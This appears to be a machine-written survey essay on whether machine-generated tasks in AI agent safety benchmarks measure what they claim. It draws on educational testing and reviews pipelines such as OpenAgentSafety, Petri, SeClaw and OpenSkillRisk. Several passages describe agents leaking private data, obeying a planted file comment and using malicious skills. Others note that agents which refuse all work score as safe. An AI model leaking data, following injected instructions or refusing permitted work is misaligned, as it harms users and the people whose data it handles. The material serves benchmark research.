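# Validity of machine-generated tasks in AI agent safety benchmarks

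## What are machine-generated safety tasks, and what would make them valid?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. It uses the results to choose its next step. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a model that plans, inputs from its surroundings, tools for acting, and a memory that carries over between steps. The difference from a chatbot matters for safety mainly because actions such as sending an email are hard to undo, whereas a filter can hold back harmful text before it reaches anyone.

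A safety benchmark for agents is a set of tasks that give an agent the opportunity to do harm, with a rule for deciding whether it did. Li and colleagues cataloged 40 such benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026. Language models increasingly write the tasks. A task is machine-generated if a model or program wrote all or most of its instructions, environment or scoring rule, and curated if people wrote it or individually selected and checked it. Generation can produce many tasks at low cost, but this does not ensure that scores on them reflect how safely an agent behaves. Researchers in educational and psychological testing already have a vocabulary for discussing whether scores measure what they are meant to.

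### The parts of a safety task

For example, a sales manager might ask an agent to email the quarterly account review to a contractor at another firm. The review is in a shared folder, and its sixth page lists one customer's home address and bank details. The contractor needs the sales figures but has no reason to see the rest.

The manager's message is the user request. The environment is the folder, the address book and the mail server, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The tools let the agent open files, look up addresses and send mail. The hazard is the combination of the sixth page and an outside recipient; neither would do any harm alone. The decision point is the step at which the agent can act either safely or unsafely. Here, the agent has the file and the address, and it can attach the review as it stands, cut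 the page, or ask the manager. The grader is the rule, program or model that classifies the run as safe or unsafe. For this task, a short script that searches the outgoing mail for the account number might be enough. The unsafe rate is the share of runs that the grader marks as unsafe.

The script can't distinguish safe behavior from failure, because an outbox without the account number looks the same whether the agent removed the page or never managed to log in to the file server. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using two graders. The benchmark gives agents a real browser, file system and command line, along with simulated colleagues, and a script for each task inspects the final state of the environment. A language model, GPT-4.1, also checks the record of the run for unsafe attempts that left no trace there, and labels the run a "failure" if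 the agent never reached the point of danger. Across seven models of the time, 35% to 49% of tasks ended in failure, usually because the agent had trouble navigating websites or logging in, or misused tools. Today's stronger agents should get stuck less often on the same tasks, though harder tasks will bring the problem back.

The grader was a large source of error. Two experts read 100 runs by GPT-4o and agreed 94% of the time. They labeled about 72% of the runs unsafe and 21% failures. When GPT-4.1 graded the same runs, it labeled 36% unsafe, half the experts' rate, and 42% failures.

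### Why developers generate tasks, and how

The obvious reason to generate tasks by machine is to save time. When Anthropic presented a generator called Bloom, it said that evaluations take a long time to develop and then risk going out of date through contamination or saturation. Contamination happens when the text of a public test gets into the training data of later models, which may then have learned the right behavior for those particular tasks. Saturation happens when models improve so much that the test no longer probes what its makers cared about.

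Another motive for generating tasks by machine is coverage. A team that writes a few dozen tasks by hand will miss most of the ways an agent could misbehave. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the model capabilities of concern under the EU's AI Act. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Machine generation reduces cost, and fresh tasks help with contamination. The benefit to coverage is less certain, because a model told to write a thousand privacy tasks may write much the same task a thousand times.

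Generation methods differ in how much they leave to the machine. The most conservative method uses the machine only to make variants of a task written by a human. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 seed tasks and their grading scripts by hand, then had GPT-4o change the social setting and the simulated colleagues while keeping the core problem and the tools. They checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. In the account review, this method might change the contractor to an auditor and the customer to a patient, but leave the private page and the script almost unchanged. Educational testers call such a set of tasks an item family.

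A generator can also work from a written specification instead of a base task. Bloom builds a suite of tests from a researcher's description of a behavior. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, had school social workers help fill in a template covering who uses the system, what a good answer consists of, what every example must contain and what may vary. A language model then wrote the test prompts from that template. For the account review, the specification might be "discloses personal data to recipients who have no need of it", and the model would invent the manager, the file and the recipient. People still decide what to measure, but the model determines what each task looks like.

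In the loosest arrangement, no finished task exists before the run begins. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives a short seed instruction to an "auditor" model, which plays the user and simulates the tools while the agent responds. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. The auditor would make up the account review when the agent tried to open it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, comes with more than 170 seeds, and Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Because the auditor improvises, it can test an agent in situations that no one planned for. But each agent's actions shape what the auditor does next, so two agents never take quite the same test, which makes them harder to compare.

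### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental properties, apply the term "validity" to the meaning of test scores and the actions people take because of them, rather than to the test itself. Messick argued for this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). American testing organizations took the same position in their 2014 joint standards and rejected the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Suppose an agent has an unsafe rate of 30% on five hundred versions of the account-review task. That result might support the statement that the agent mishandles customer data in office email, but it would be almost no evidence about whether a hospital can trust the agent with medical records.

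A validity argument starts from a construct, the property that the test's makers want to measure, such as an agent's tendency to leak private data. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the score. Validity is a matter of degree, as Messick's *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) stressed, and later findings can raise or lower it.

Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test misses important parts of the construct. If all five hundred tasks involve bank details in an email attachment, for example, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would paste a customer's address into a public bug report. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, such as a confusing instruction or a login page that only some agents can handle.

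Messick divided the irrelevant influences into difficulty, which lowers the scores of the people it affects, as convoluted wording does in a mathematics exam, and easiness, which raises them. In a safety test, however, irrelevant difficulty often makes an agent look better, because an agent cannot leak a file it fails to find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a test of airline customer service, where some requests were deliberately impossible and the right response was to refuse them. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks and beat one that ran on GPT-4o. Human vetting does not guarantee validity either. People had checked the tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by hand, but wrong solutions still passed often enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions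 incorrect.

### What counts as evidence

The 2014 standards sort validity evidence into five kinds, and the account-review task can serve to illustrate each.

Evidence from content concerns how well the tasks match the domain. Experts in data protection could list the kinds of recipient and personal data that matter, and check which combinations the tasks include. Truong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score, which is roughly the share of expected combinations that have at least a minimum number of examples. Four kinds of recipient and five kinds of data make twenty combinations, so a thousand tasks that all fall into eight of them would score about 0.4, however varied their wording.

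Evidence from response processes concerns how the agent reached its action. An agent might open the review, notice the bank details and send them anyway, or it might attach the file without reading it. Both runs end with the same leak, but they would count differently in a test of carelessness than in a test of disregard for privacy. This kind of evidence also covers the graders. For example, the unsafe rate halved when GPT-4.1 was the grader, which weakens any interpretation that relies on that grader alone.

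Internal structure means the pattern of results across tasks. If the construct is a single tendency, agents that leak in one kind of task should be more likely to leak in the others. If the results fall into two unrelated clusters, the tasks measure two constructs, which a single average would obscure.

Evidence based on relations to other variables compares scores with outside measurements. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence), agree less with measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence), and predict relevant behavior elsewhere. All three are hard to show in AI testing, because the natural comparison for a new benchmark is an older one that nobody has validated either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) works around this by comparing groups of benchmarks within a set of fifty-six. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a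 design feature, such as score format or task structure, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept. This is a concern for generated suites, because a single generator may give every task the same format.

The fifth kind of evidence comes from the consequences of using the test. A company that always ships the model with the lowest unsafe rate might favor agents that are bad at opening attachments. That would count against the interpretation, because the harm comes from irrelevant variance. Both Messick and the standards distinguish this from a bad outcome that follows from an accurate score, which is a policy problem.

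Few AI benchmarks come with much evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of them. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also observed that alignment benchmarks often target properties with disputed definitions, such as "harmlessness". Privacy benchmarks have the same problem, since people can disagree about whether, for example, a contractor who has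 signed a confidentiality agreement may see a particular page of a document.

### Repeatable is not the same as valid

A measurement is reliable if the same agent gets about the same score when someone repeats the runs or a second grader marks them. Reliability is necessary for validity but far from sufficient. An agent that can never open the attachment will have an unsafe rate of zero every time, which is perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of discretion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce a score while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure.

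What a generated item is meant to test must also match what a reader finds in it. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, had GPT-4o write 8,376 multiple-choice items on 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to need for power. Each item had a hidden label giving the range of levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which a given answer would be right. A second model, GPT-5.1, read each item without the label and worked out the range. It matched both endpoints exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level on both in 83.2%. Even a one-level error matters, because each item was built to separate two neighboring levels, and an error of that size is enough to make it an item about a different boundary. This check compares one model's reading with another's and, as Romero and colleagues point out, does not measure the tendencies of any AI system.

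### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what an agent can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A tendency to leak data is a propensity, but a task can reveal it only if the agent is capable enough to reach the point where it could leak the data.

The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers and test questions on one scale. For a capability, the standard formula for the probability of success is

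P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the agent's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness with which the task separates strong agents from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity there can be too much as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Success is now likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and A scales the peak to 1. If θ is the agent's caution, an agent below l emails the bank details to the contractor, and one above u declines to send any report to anyone. An unsafe rate counts only the first failure, so an agent that refuses to do any work gets a perfect score. To guard against that, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also report how often the agent did the right thing from start to finish, which ranged from 17% to 40% across their seven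 models.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy questions so that a wrong answer would point to a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Agent tasks are seldom that easy, and the results of Vijayvargiya and colleagues show that this can affect how models rank. Among runs that reached the decision point, GPT-5 was unsafe in 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 in 62.8%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed to get that far in 48.9% of tasks, compared with 34.8% for GPT-5. If those failures are counted as safe, the unsafe rates across all tasks are roughly 34% for GPT-5 and 32% for DeepSeek-R1, which reverses the order.

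### Three claims of increasing strength

People draw three kinds of conclusion from an unsafe rate. The most modest is that the model is unsafe on these tasks. This conclusion only describes what happened in particular runs, so the tasks don't have to represent anything else. It does require working environments, an accurate grader and a record of how many runs reached the decision point. One well-documented run in which the agent opened the review, noted the bank details and mailed them out is enough to show that the behavior occurs, whether a person or a machine wrote the task.

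"Model A is safer than model B" goes further, because it is nearly always a claim about more than the tasks tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for such comparisons. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and the observed rates must be valid measurements of them. To illustrate the first condition, they point out that nobody would compare a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing one agent's unsafe rate over all tasks with another's rate over only the tasks it reached is the same mistake. A significance test cannot fix this, because it accounts for chance variation but not for systematic mismeasurement.

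Calling one model "safer" than another also suggests a general ranking, and there is little evidence for one. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orderings). The result was 0.10, about what chance would produce. Four benchmarks are not many, and these covered three different types of risk, so the result does not show that any one of them is faulty. "Safety" may be several constructs. Either way, a good test could support a claim like "A leaks less private data than B in office email," but usually not "A is safer than B."

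"This model is safe to deploy" is the strongest of the three claims. It combines a prediction about untested situations with a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the agent leaks private data at 1% of decision points. A firm that sends 10,000 reports a month, one in fifty of which contains private data, would face 200 decision points and about two leaks a month. Only the 1% comes from the test. The other numbers come from the firm's own records, and whether two leaks a month are acceptable depends on what is leaked. Even zero leaks in 300 independent runs would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true leak rate of about 1%.

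Propensity also depends on an agent's working conditions, which change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that deal with other organizations' agents, whose workings the tester cannot see. Simulated versions of those agents may not behave like the real ones, and results from past data can become outdated in an open environment. The less a deployer knows about future conditions, the more the assessment must rely on what the agent can do rather than on what it tended to do in the test.

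## What has educational testing learned from generating test questions?

Testing organizations turned to computer-generated questions for much the same reasons as AI developers. When an exam runs all year, some of its questions leak and have to be replaced. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites estimates that one expert-written question costs $1,500 to $2,500, and that a 40-question exam given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A bank of that size would cost $3 million to $5 million. Automatic item generation, which uses computers to produce test questions ("items"), was meant to reduce that cost. Its history also shows how well generated items work with real test-takers.

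### From one word problem to many

*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example for sixth-graders. Ann has paid $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 per square meter, and the pupil must choose the length of each side from 5.8, 6.8, 4.8 and 7.3 meters. The area is 1,525 ÷ 45, or about 33.9 square meters, so each side is √33.9, or about 5.8 meters.

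To generate more problems like this, a developer first writes an item model, a template that keeps most of the wording fixed and turns the rest into slots. Here the payment can be $1,525, $1,600 or $1,675, and the price can be $30 or $45. Formulas give the answer options. The correct answer is √(payment ÷ price), and the wrong ones are that value plus 1, minus 1 and plus 1.5.

Next, the developer sorts the slots into radicals and incidentals. A radical is a feature that should change the item's difficulty, and an incidental is a surface feature that should not. The payment and the price are incidentals because every combination takes the same two operations. The shape of the lawn is a radical because a pupil asked for the radius of a circular lawn has to know another formula and divide by π before taking the root.

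A program then fills the slots. Three payments and two prices give six items about square lawns, and using the same combinations for circular lawns brings the total to twelve. The six square-lawn items are isomorphs, which should be equally difficult. A square-lawn item and a circular-lawn item are variants, which should differ in difficulty.

Experts can then review the template and a few samples instead of every item, but any flaw in the template affects every item in the family. In the lawn template, for example, the correct answer is always the second-smallest option, so a pupil who noticed this could answer all twelve items without knowing what a square root is.

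The last step is a pilot, in which a sample of test-takers answers the items so that the developer can estimate how difficult each one is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Gierl and Lai point out that this is often not feasible for thousands of items. The developer can instead estimate these values for a template, or for the item it came from, and assign them to the whole family. This saves a lot of money if the incidentals really are incidental, but the developer is guessing how people will respond. Suppose the developer added a price of $25. A payment of $1,600 would then buy exactly 64 square meters, and the answer would be a whole number, 8. Many pupils would probably find that item easier, although only an "incidental" had changed.

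### Cloning a good item or predicting a new one

The isomorphic lawn problems are an example of generation from weak theory, in which the developer takes an item with a good track record and relies on experience to decide what can change without spoiling it. This works in broad subjects, but it doesn't explain why the original item was difficult, and experts are often poor at judging difficulty. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a critical review of the field, reports that correlations between the difficulty experts predicted and the difficulty test-takers experienced have ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80.

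Generation from strong theory starts with a model of the mental steps that an item requires, and uses it to predict the difficulty of items that nobody has answered yet. Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, develops the idea with matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and works out what completes the pattern. Earlier research by Carpenter, Just and Shell had traced the difficulty of these puzzles to the number of rules a person has to keep in mind and to how abstract the rules are. Embretson added three features that make the figures themselves harder to read: overlay, fusion and distortion. The predicted difficulty b of a puzzle is then a weighted sum,

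b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₅q₅,

where the q's are the puzzle's scores on the five features, and the w's are weights estimated from people's answers to earlier puzzles. If each extra rule adds 0.5 to the difficulty, for example, a puzzle with four rules should be 1.0 harder than an otherwise similar puzzle with two. The developer can choose the q's, generate the puzzle and see whether the prediction holds.

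In most studies that followed Embretson's approach, predicted and observed difficulties correlated at 0.70 to 0.90, so the features accounted for roughly half to four-fifths of the variation in difficulty. Predictions this accurate may make piloting unnecessary. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, simulated tests that used predicted difficulties instead of piloted ones. These tests needed only a few more items to reach the same accuracy, and fewer extra items when the features explained more of the difficulty. However, the simulation treated whatever the theory missed as random noise that affected every test-taker equally. An overlooked feature that made items harder for one group of people could cause larger errors.

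The main obstacle to using strong theory is that little of it exists. When Gierl and colleagues wrote in 2008, it covered only specific tasks such as mental rotation.

### When a correct prediction is evidence of validity

Embretson saw generating items from theory as a way to test validity as well as save money. She distinguishes two parts of construct validity. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve the items. Nomothetic span concerns how the scores relate to other measures. Traditional validation relied mostly on evidence of nomothetic span, which researchers could only collect once the test existed. Generating items from theory lets them test construct representation while they design the items. For example, researchers might theorize that matrix puzzles with more rules place a greater load on working memory. If newly generated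 puzzles are as difficult as the theory predicts, the test probably draws on working memory.

*A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) similarly treats an item model, the template for generating items, as a prediction about how those items will behave. Each use of the test checks that prediction. If supposedly equivalent items differ in difficulty, the developers don't fully understand what the items demand.

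The argument fails if the feature that predicts difficulty is unrelated to the construct. A developer who treated sentence length as a radical in math problems might predict difficulty very well, but the test would partly measure reading. The 2025 review describes a study in which Arendasy and Sommer found that some design features of matrix puzzles, none of them central to reasoning, made differential item functioning between men and women more likely. Differential item functioning means that an item is harder for one group than for another with the same level of the construct. The resulting differences in performance did not extend to inductive reasoning in general.

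Features can also occur together, so nobody can tell which of them matters. Embretson notes that in existing matrix tests, the way the figures were displayed was correlated with the number of rules. A program can solve this problem by generating questions with every combination of display and rule count.

Shortcuts are harder to detect. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, give the example of a quantitative reasoning test that people solve mainly by studying the wrong answer options. Such a test would not support the claim that it measures reasoning. If pupils discovered the second-smallest-option rule, all the lawn problems would be equally easy, and the template would appear to have produced perfect isomorphs. Equal difficulty is therefore weak evidence about what a family of items measures. Bejar and colleagues warned that test-takers could exploit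 similarities between items from one template. Their published example asks whether a distance on a map is longer than a given number of inches or centimeters, and the correct answer is the same in every version.

Even an accurate theory of what makes questions difficult does not establish nomothetic span, which is how test scores relate to other measures. A puzzle could tax working memory exactly as the theory predicts, yet scores on it could still poorly predict how someone will do at university.

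### Do items from the same template behave alike?

Bejar and colleagues tested weak-theory generation on the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use in admissions. In their adaptive version, the computer chose each item based on the test taker's previous answers. They turned 147 of the 408 items in an existing pool into templates and left the rest unchanged. Whenever the computer selected a template, it generated a new item on the spot and assigned it values based on those of the original item.

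In a simulation where items from the same template varied in difficulty, scores became less precise but not consistently too high or too low. This result depends on the assumption that the generated items were, on average, as difficult as the originals. If a generator made every item easier than its original, scores would be too high.

In the field study, 243 students with usable data took a 28-item test in which 14 to 21 items came from templates. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, about as well as two sittings of the real exam correlate. They averaged 693 points on the test, compared with 718 on the earlier exam. The researchers suggested regression to the mean and lower motivation as reasons for the drop, but could not confirm either. The average for all GRE takers was 565, so these students were unusually strong. A quarter to a half of each test was made up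 of ordinary items, so the correlation does not describe the generated items alone.

A second test gave more direct evidence. The researchers wrote three forms from the same 20 templates, so that each position held a different item from the same family. Item difficulties correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between forms, and the average time students spent on an item was also similar. But experienced test developers had already screened the templates strictly, writing out sample items by hand and rejecting templates whose items varied too much in difficulty. The team also left out sets of questions about tables and charts, partly because making the generated data look credible would have taken a lot of work.

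The assumption that incidentals don't affect difficulty had less support in Luxembourg's national school tests. For *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) wrote 48 templates and generated 612 math items for Grades 1, 3 and 5, using pictures in place of most of the text. In one template, first-graders put objects in order. The sort direction was a radical, because descending order should be harder than the more intuitive ascending order, and the choice of objects was an incidental. The study covered 35,058 pupils, but the generated items were in separate booklets, and between 365 and 818 pupils completed each booklet.

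The pictures often affected difficulty when they should not have. In numbers and arithmetic, changing the context changed the difficulty of six of the seven Grade 1 templates that varied it, seven of eight in Grade 3, and two of eight in Grade 5. In geometry, context affected half the templates in Grade 1 and a quarter in Grade 5. Sonnleitner and colleagues looked for a common theme among the contexts that caused problems and found none, so they could not offer a rule for avoiding them. In eight of the 24 templates in each subject, context also affected children with a migration background differently from other children. The language children spoke at home made much less difference, which suggests that replacing words with pictures doesn't remove cultural knowledge from a test.

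The researchers report that their features explained 82% of items in arithmetic and 65% in geometry, averaged over templates. Counting individual items gives about 80% and 54%. Items counted as explained if those with the same features could share one difficulty value without fitting the data significantly worse. This standard is rather lenient, and the researchers could also add features after seeing the results and give misfitting items their own values. The results are therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new items, and Sonnleitner and colleagues say that a study of new items should come next.

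### What changes when a language model writes the item

A template also records everything that can vary. If a developer instead asks a language model for twenty problems like Ann's lawn, the model may change the shape, the wording, the number of steps and the amount of irrelevant detail all at once. Some features still make one problem harder than another, but the developer has neither listed these radicals nor set their values. The answer key is also more likely to contain errors, because no formula calculates it.

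Machine-generated questions can still work well. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, had OpenAI's o3-mini write multiple-choice questions from the materials of individual college courses. The same model judged each question, and examples of good and bad ones were added to the prompt. One rejected question asked which mistake would get a lab report returned ungraded. After twenty questions were judged good, a final round of judging removed any that didn't suit the course or whose answer looked wrong, and kept the ten hardest.

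These exams were taken by 1,208 students in 71 classes. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered human-written questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement, a program of college-level courses in American high schools. Every student had also taken the same test of quantitative reasoning, so the researchers could place both sets of questions on one scale. The generated questions were easier, with 60% answered correctly against 39% of the human-written ones, but they separated strong students from weak ones about as well. At the ability level where each exam worked best, reliability averaged 0.79 for the generated questions and 0.72 for the human-written ones.

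Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random, and the human-written questions covered only statistics. A language model also chose which of those questions each class received, so the comparison was not with exams that experts had written for the course. The analysis gave each student a single ability score for the general reasoning test and the course exam together, so a question that rewarded general quantitative skill could look good even if it measured little of what the student had learned in the course.

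The results also show that difficulty is hard to control through a prompt. The prompt specified a set of questions on which the average student would score around 50%, and the procedure then selected the hardest ones, but the exams were still easier than this target.

Few studies have tried to recover the radicals from items written by language models. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, features that researchers had specified explained 57% of the variation in difficulty among German vocabulary items, but only 29% among listening-comprehension items. Such features usually explained more of the variation for rule-based generators, although these mostly produced other kinds of items, such as puzzles and math problems. After expert review, one team kept 454 of 789 generated reading items, while another kept 99% of its listening items. In a study of pharmacy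 questions, even some that experts had approved had negative discrimination, which means that stronger students were less likely than weaker ones to get them right.

Kıyak and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, use a language model to help a medical expert write the template, then fill its slots with an ordinary program. This method retains the list of what can vary between questions. When doctors answered a random sample of 35 questions made this way, 92.6% of their decisions matched the answer key.

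### What carries over from students to agents

The most obvious difference between educational tests and agent safety tests is the number of test-takers. About 92 students took each of the three GRE forms. With that many, the standard error for an item of medium difficulty is about 0.21 on the log-odds scale that Bejar and colleagues used. With twelve test-takers, the number of models that Li and colleagues compared in their study of safety benchmarks, it would be about 0.58. The difficulties of the 20 items on each GRE form had a standard deviation of only 0.36 to 0.47, so the error would be larger than the variation in difficulty being measured. Even 0.58 is optimistic, because the calculation treats the twelve models as independent. Models from the same company, or with similar training data, may share weaknesses. Running each model more often improves the estimate for that model but does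 not add test-takers.

Having few test-takers also makes grading mistakes harder to find. In education, if weak students do better on a question than strong ones (negative discrimination), the answer key may be wrong. To use the same check on a safety task, a developer would need to know which agents are safest overall, and current benchmarks rank them differently. Correct answers are also less certain for safety tasks than for math questions, because people disagree about what counts as a privacy breach.

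Incidentals can affect the result in more ways when a task is long. The lawn template fixes everything the pupil sees, but in the account-review task, what the agent sees depends on what it does. Changing the customer to a patient might also change the file name, which might change the search results and therefore whether the agent finds the file. The charts and tables that the GRE team left out were much simpler than a simulated office.

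Generated isomorphs may also protect against leaks less than you'd expect from their number. According to the 2025 review, when people retake a test whose items differ only in surface features, their scores often rise almost as much as when the items are identical. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a reworded agent task is a new one, though whether training on one version improves behavior on the others needs to be tested separately.

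The largest gap concerns the radicals. In all three studies, more ability meant a better chance of a correct answer, and a radical only had to make the item harder. In agent safety, more caution is not always better, and an agent can leak data because it lacks either skill or discretion. Moving the bank details from page 6 of the review to page 60 would probably raise the unsafe rate. A theory could correctly predict that increase, but the extra leaks might only show that the agent had stopped reading. Giving the contractor a plausible excuse for wanting the details would test discretion better. To apply Embretson's argument to agent safety, a developer would need a theory of which features affect the agent's ability to notice the hazard and which affect its willingness to act on it. The developer would then have to vary the two kinds of feature independently.

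A supposed incidental is much easier to check on an agent than on a first-grader, because a tester can reset the agent's memory and give it the same task a hundred times, then change one feature and run it a hundred times more. A child who has solved the lawn problem once, however, brings that experience to the next attempt. A developer could find out in an afternoon whether an agent leaks more often when the customer is changed to a patient, although the answer might be different for the next model.

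## How are agent safety tasks generated and filtered?

An agent task has several parts, and a mistake in any of them can change the score without anyone noticing. Developers therefore check generated tasks before adding them to a benchmark, by reading them or running them with a few models. If developers then keep only the tasks that some model failed, they change the benchmark's unsafe rate.

### From a risk label to a working task

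*SeClaw* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of a pipeline that generates security tasks for OpenClaw, a framework for agents that work with files, tools and a lasting memory. Each task begins with a label for the source of the risk. The source can be part of the agent's setup, such as a tool or a stored memory; the user's request; something in the environment, such as a web page or file; or the agent's own mistakes when nothing around it is malicious.

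If the label is "environment" and the setting is office email, the account review might open with a planted comment claiming that the contractor is cleared to receive every page. Human experts and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a specification that includes the task's goal, the threat, the required files, the limits on the agent and the criteria for accepting the result. The specification must also explain how the ordinary job exposes the agent to the risk. In this example, the agent will see the comment when it opens the review to prepare it for sending.

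Another model, the synthesis agent, writes a prototype, a blueprint that specifies the tested agent's role, the user's request, the source of the risk and the unsafe behavior to look for, but contains no working files. An implementation agent then builds the executable environment, including the documents, the simulated mail service, a setup script and the evaluation files. The implementation agent has to keep the source of the risk specified in the prototype. If the false clearance appeared in the manager's message instead of the file, the task would test whether the agent obeys its user, which is a different construct.

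### What SeClaw's checks establish

A quality-checking agent reviews the prototype after each major design step and then reviews the finished files. It checks whether the risk matches the label, whether the unsafe behavior would be observable and whether the danger comes through the intended channel. These checks establish that the written parts of the task are consistent with one another. They are weaker evidence that the task makes sense, because the reviewer is also a language model and may share the writer's assumptions. For example, if both assume that no contractor may see bank details, neither will notice that this rule is missing from the task.

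Song and colleagues then test each task with a reference solution, a plain-language description of what a safe agent would do. For the account review, it might be "ignore the comment, remove page six and send the rest". They add this text to the prompt, have a moderately capable model carry it out, and require a high score from the evaluator. A pass shows that the safe outcome can be reached with the tools provided, and that the environment and the grader are consistent with the intended answer.

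But the model had the answer in front of it, so the run can't show that an agent without the answer would find the tool for removing pages, or even open the file. The run also tests the grader only on good behavior, so a grader that gave every run full marks would pass.

In the normal round, models of different capability levels attempt the task without the reference solution. Song and colleagues keep the task if it discriminates, meaning that some models act more safely than others, or if it fits an acceptable "easy" or "hard" category. They call the task ineffective if every model consistently avoids the danger. A task can discriminate among these particular models without showing whether they differ in caution or only in skill.

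When a task fails a check, the quality-checking agent writes a report that traces the fault to a component, such as the grader, the simulated service or the prompt. The other agents then revise the prototype or rebuild the files, and the task goes through validation again. Human experts help write the specifications, and human reviewers spot-check tasks for correctness, realism and coverage of the risks. Song and colleagues don't say what share of tasks the spot checks cover or how many tasks each check rejected. They also report no model results, which they plan to release later, so there is no evidence yet that the surviving tasks measure security well.

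### Tuning how obvious the danger is

In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) have a model build tasks around real hazards in skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. They collected 175,891 English-language skills from two public marketplaces, filtered them with a rule-based scanner and several language models, and selected 263 risky ones. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious, such as a monitoring helper that collects passwords. The other 124 are risky only in context. For example, one helps write a guide from a company's internal documents but sends the text to an outside service, which would be fine if the user had agreed to it.

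For each skill, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote an innocent user request, project files, a fake home directory with invented credentials, and a policy listing what the agent may and may not do. Local stand-ins replaced outside services and logged every call. Each written task went through a review, then a trial run with a smaller model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. A reviewing model then read the execution trace, a record of the agent's actions, and checked whether the agent had used the skill naturally and reached the risky decision point. It also checked whether there was a safe way to finish the job and whether any wording made the danger too explicit.

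The plainly malicious skills went through this cycle once. The context-dependent ones went through it twice, and Liu and colleagues used the second pass to adjust the files and expected behavior so that the risk was not too obvious and the unsafe action was not necessary. This is a sensible way to avoid trivial tasks, but it also lets the developers control how obvious the danger is. Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, the average unsafe rate was 22.0% for plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for context-dependent ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents handle contextual risks less well. They may be right, but some of the difference may come from the second round of tuning, which only the contextual tasks had.

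The choice of trial model could matter too. The trial model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, was also included in the final test. Of the 15 systems, it had the fifth-highest unsafe rate on the malicious skills but the highest on the contextual ones, at 50.0%. The two rounds of revision may have fitted the tasks to its weaknesses, or it may be poor at judging context because it is a small model. Comparing tasks tuned on different models could separate these explanations.

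A control experiment gives better evidence that the hazards work as intended. Liu and colleagues ran three models on the same tasks with and without the risky skill. On the contextual tasks, adding the skill raised the share of unsafe runs from 5.6% to 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 25.0% to 47.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini's rate without the skill was already about half its rate with it, so the 47.6% also reflects unsafe behavior unrelated to the skill.

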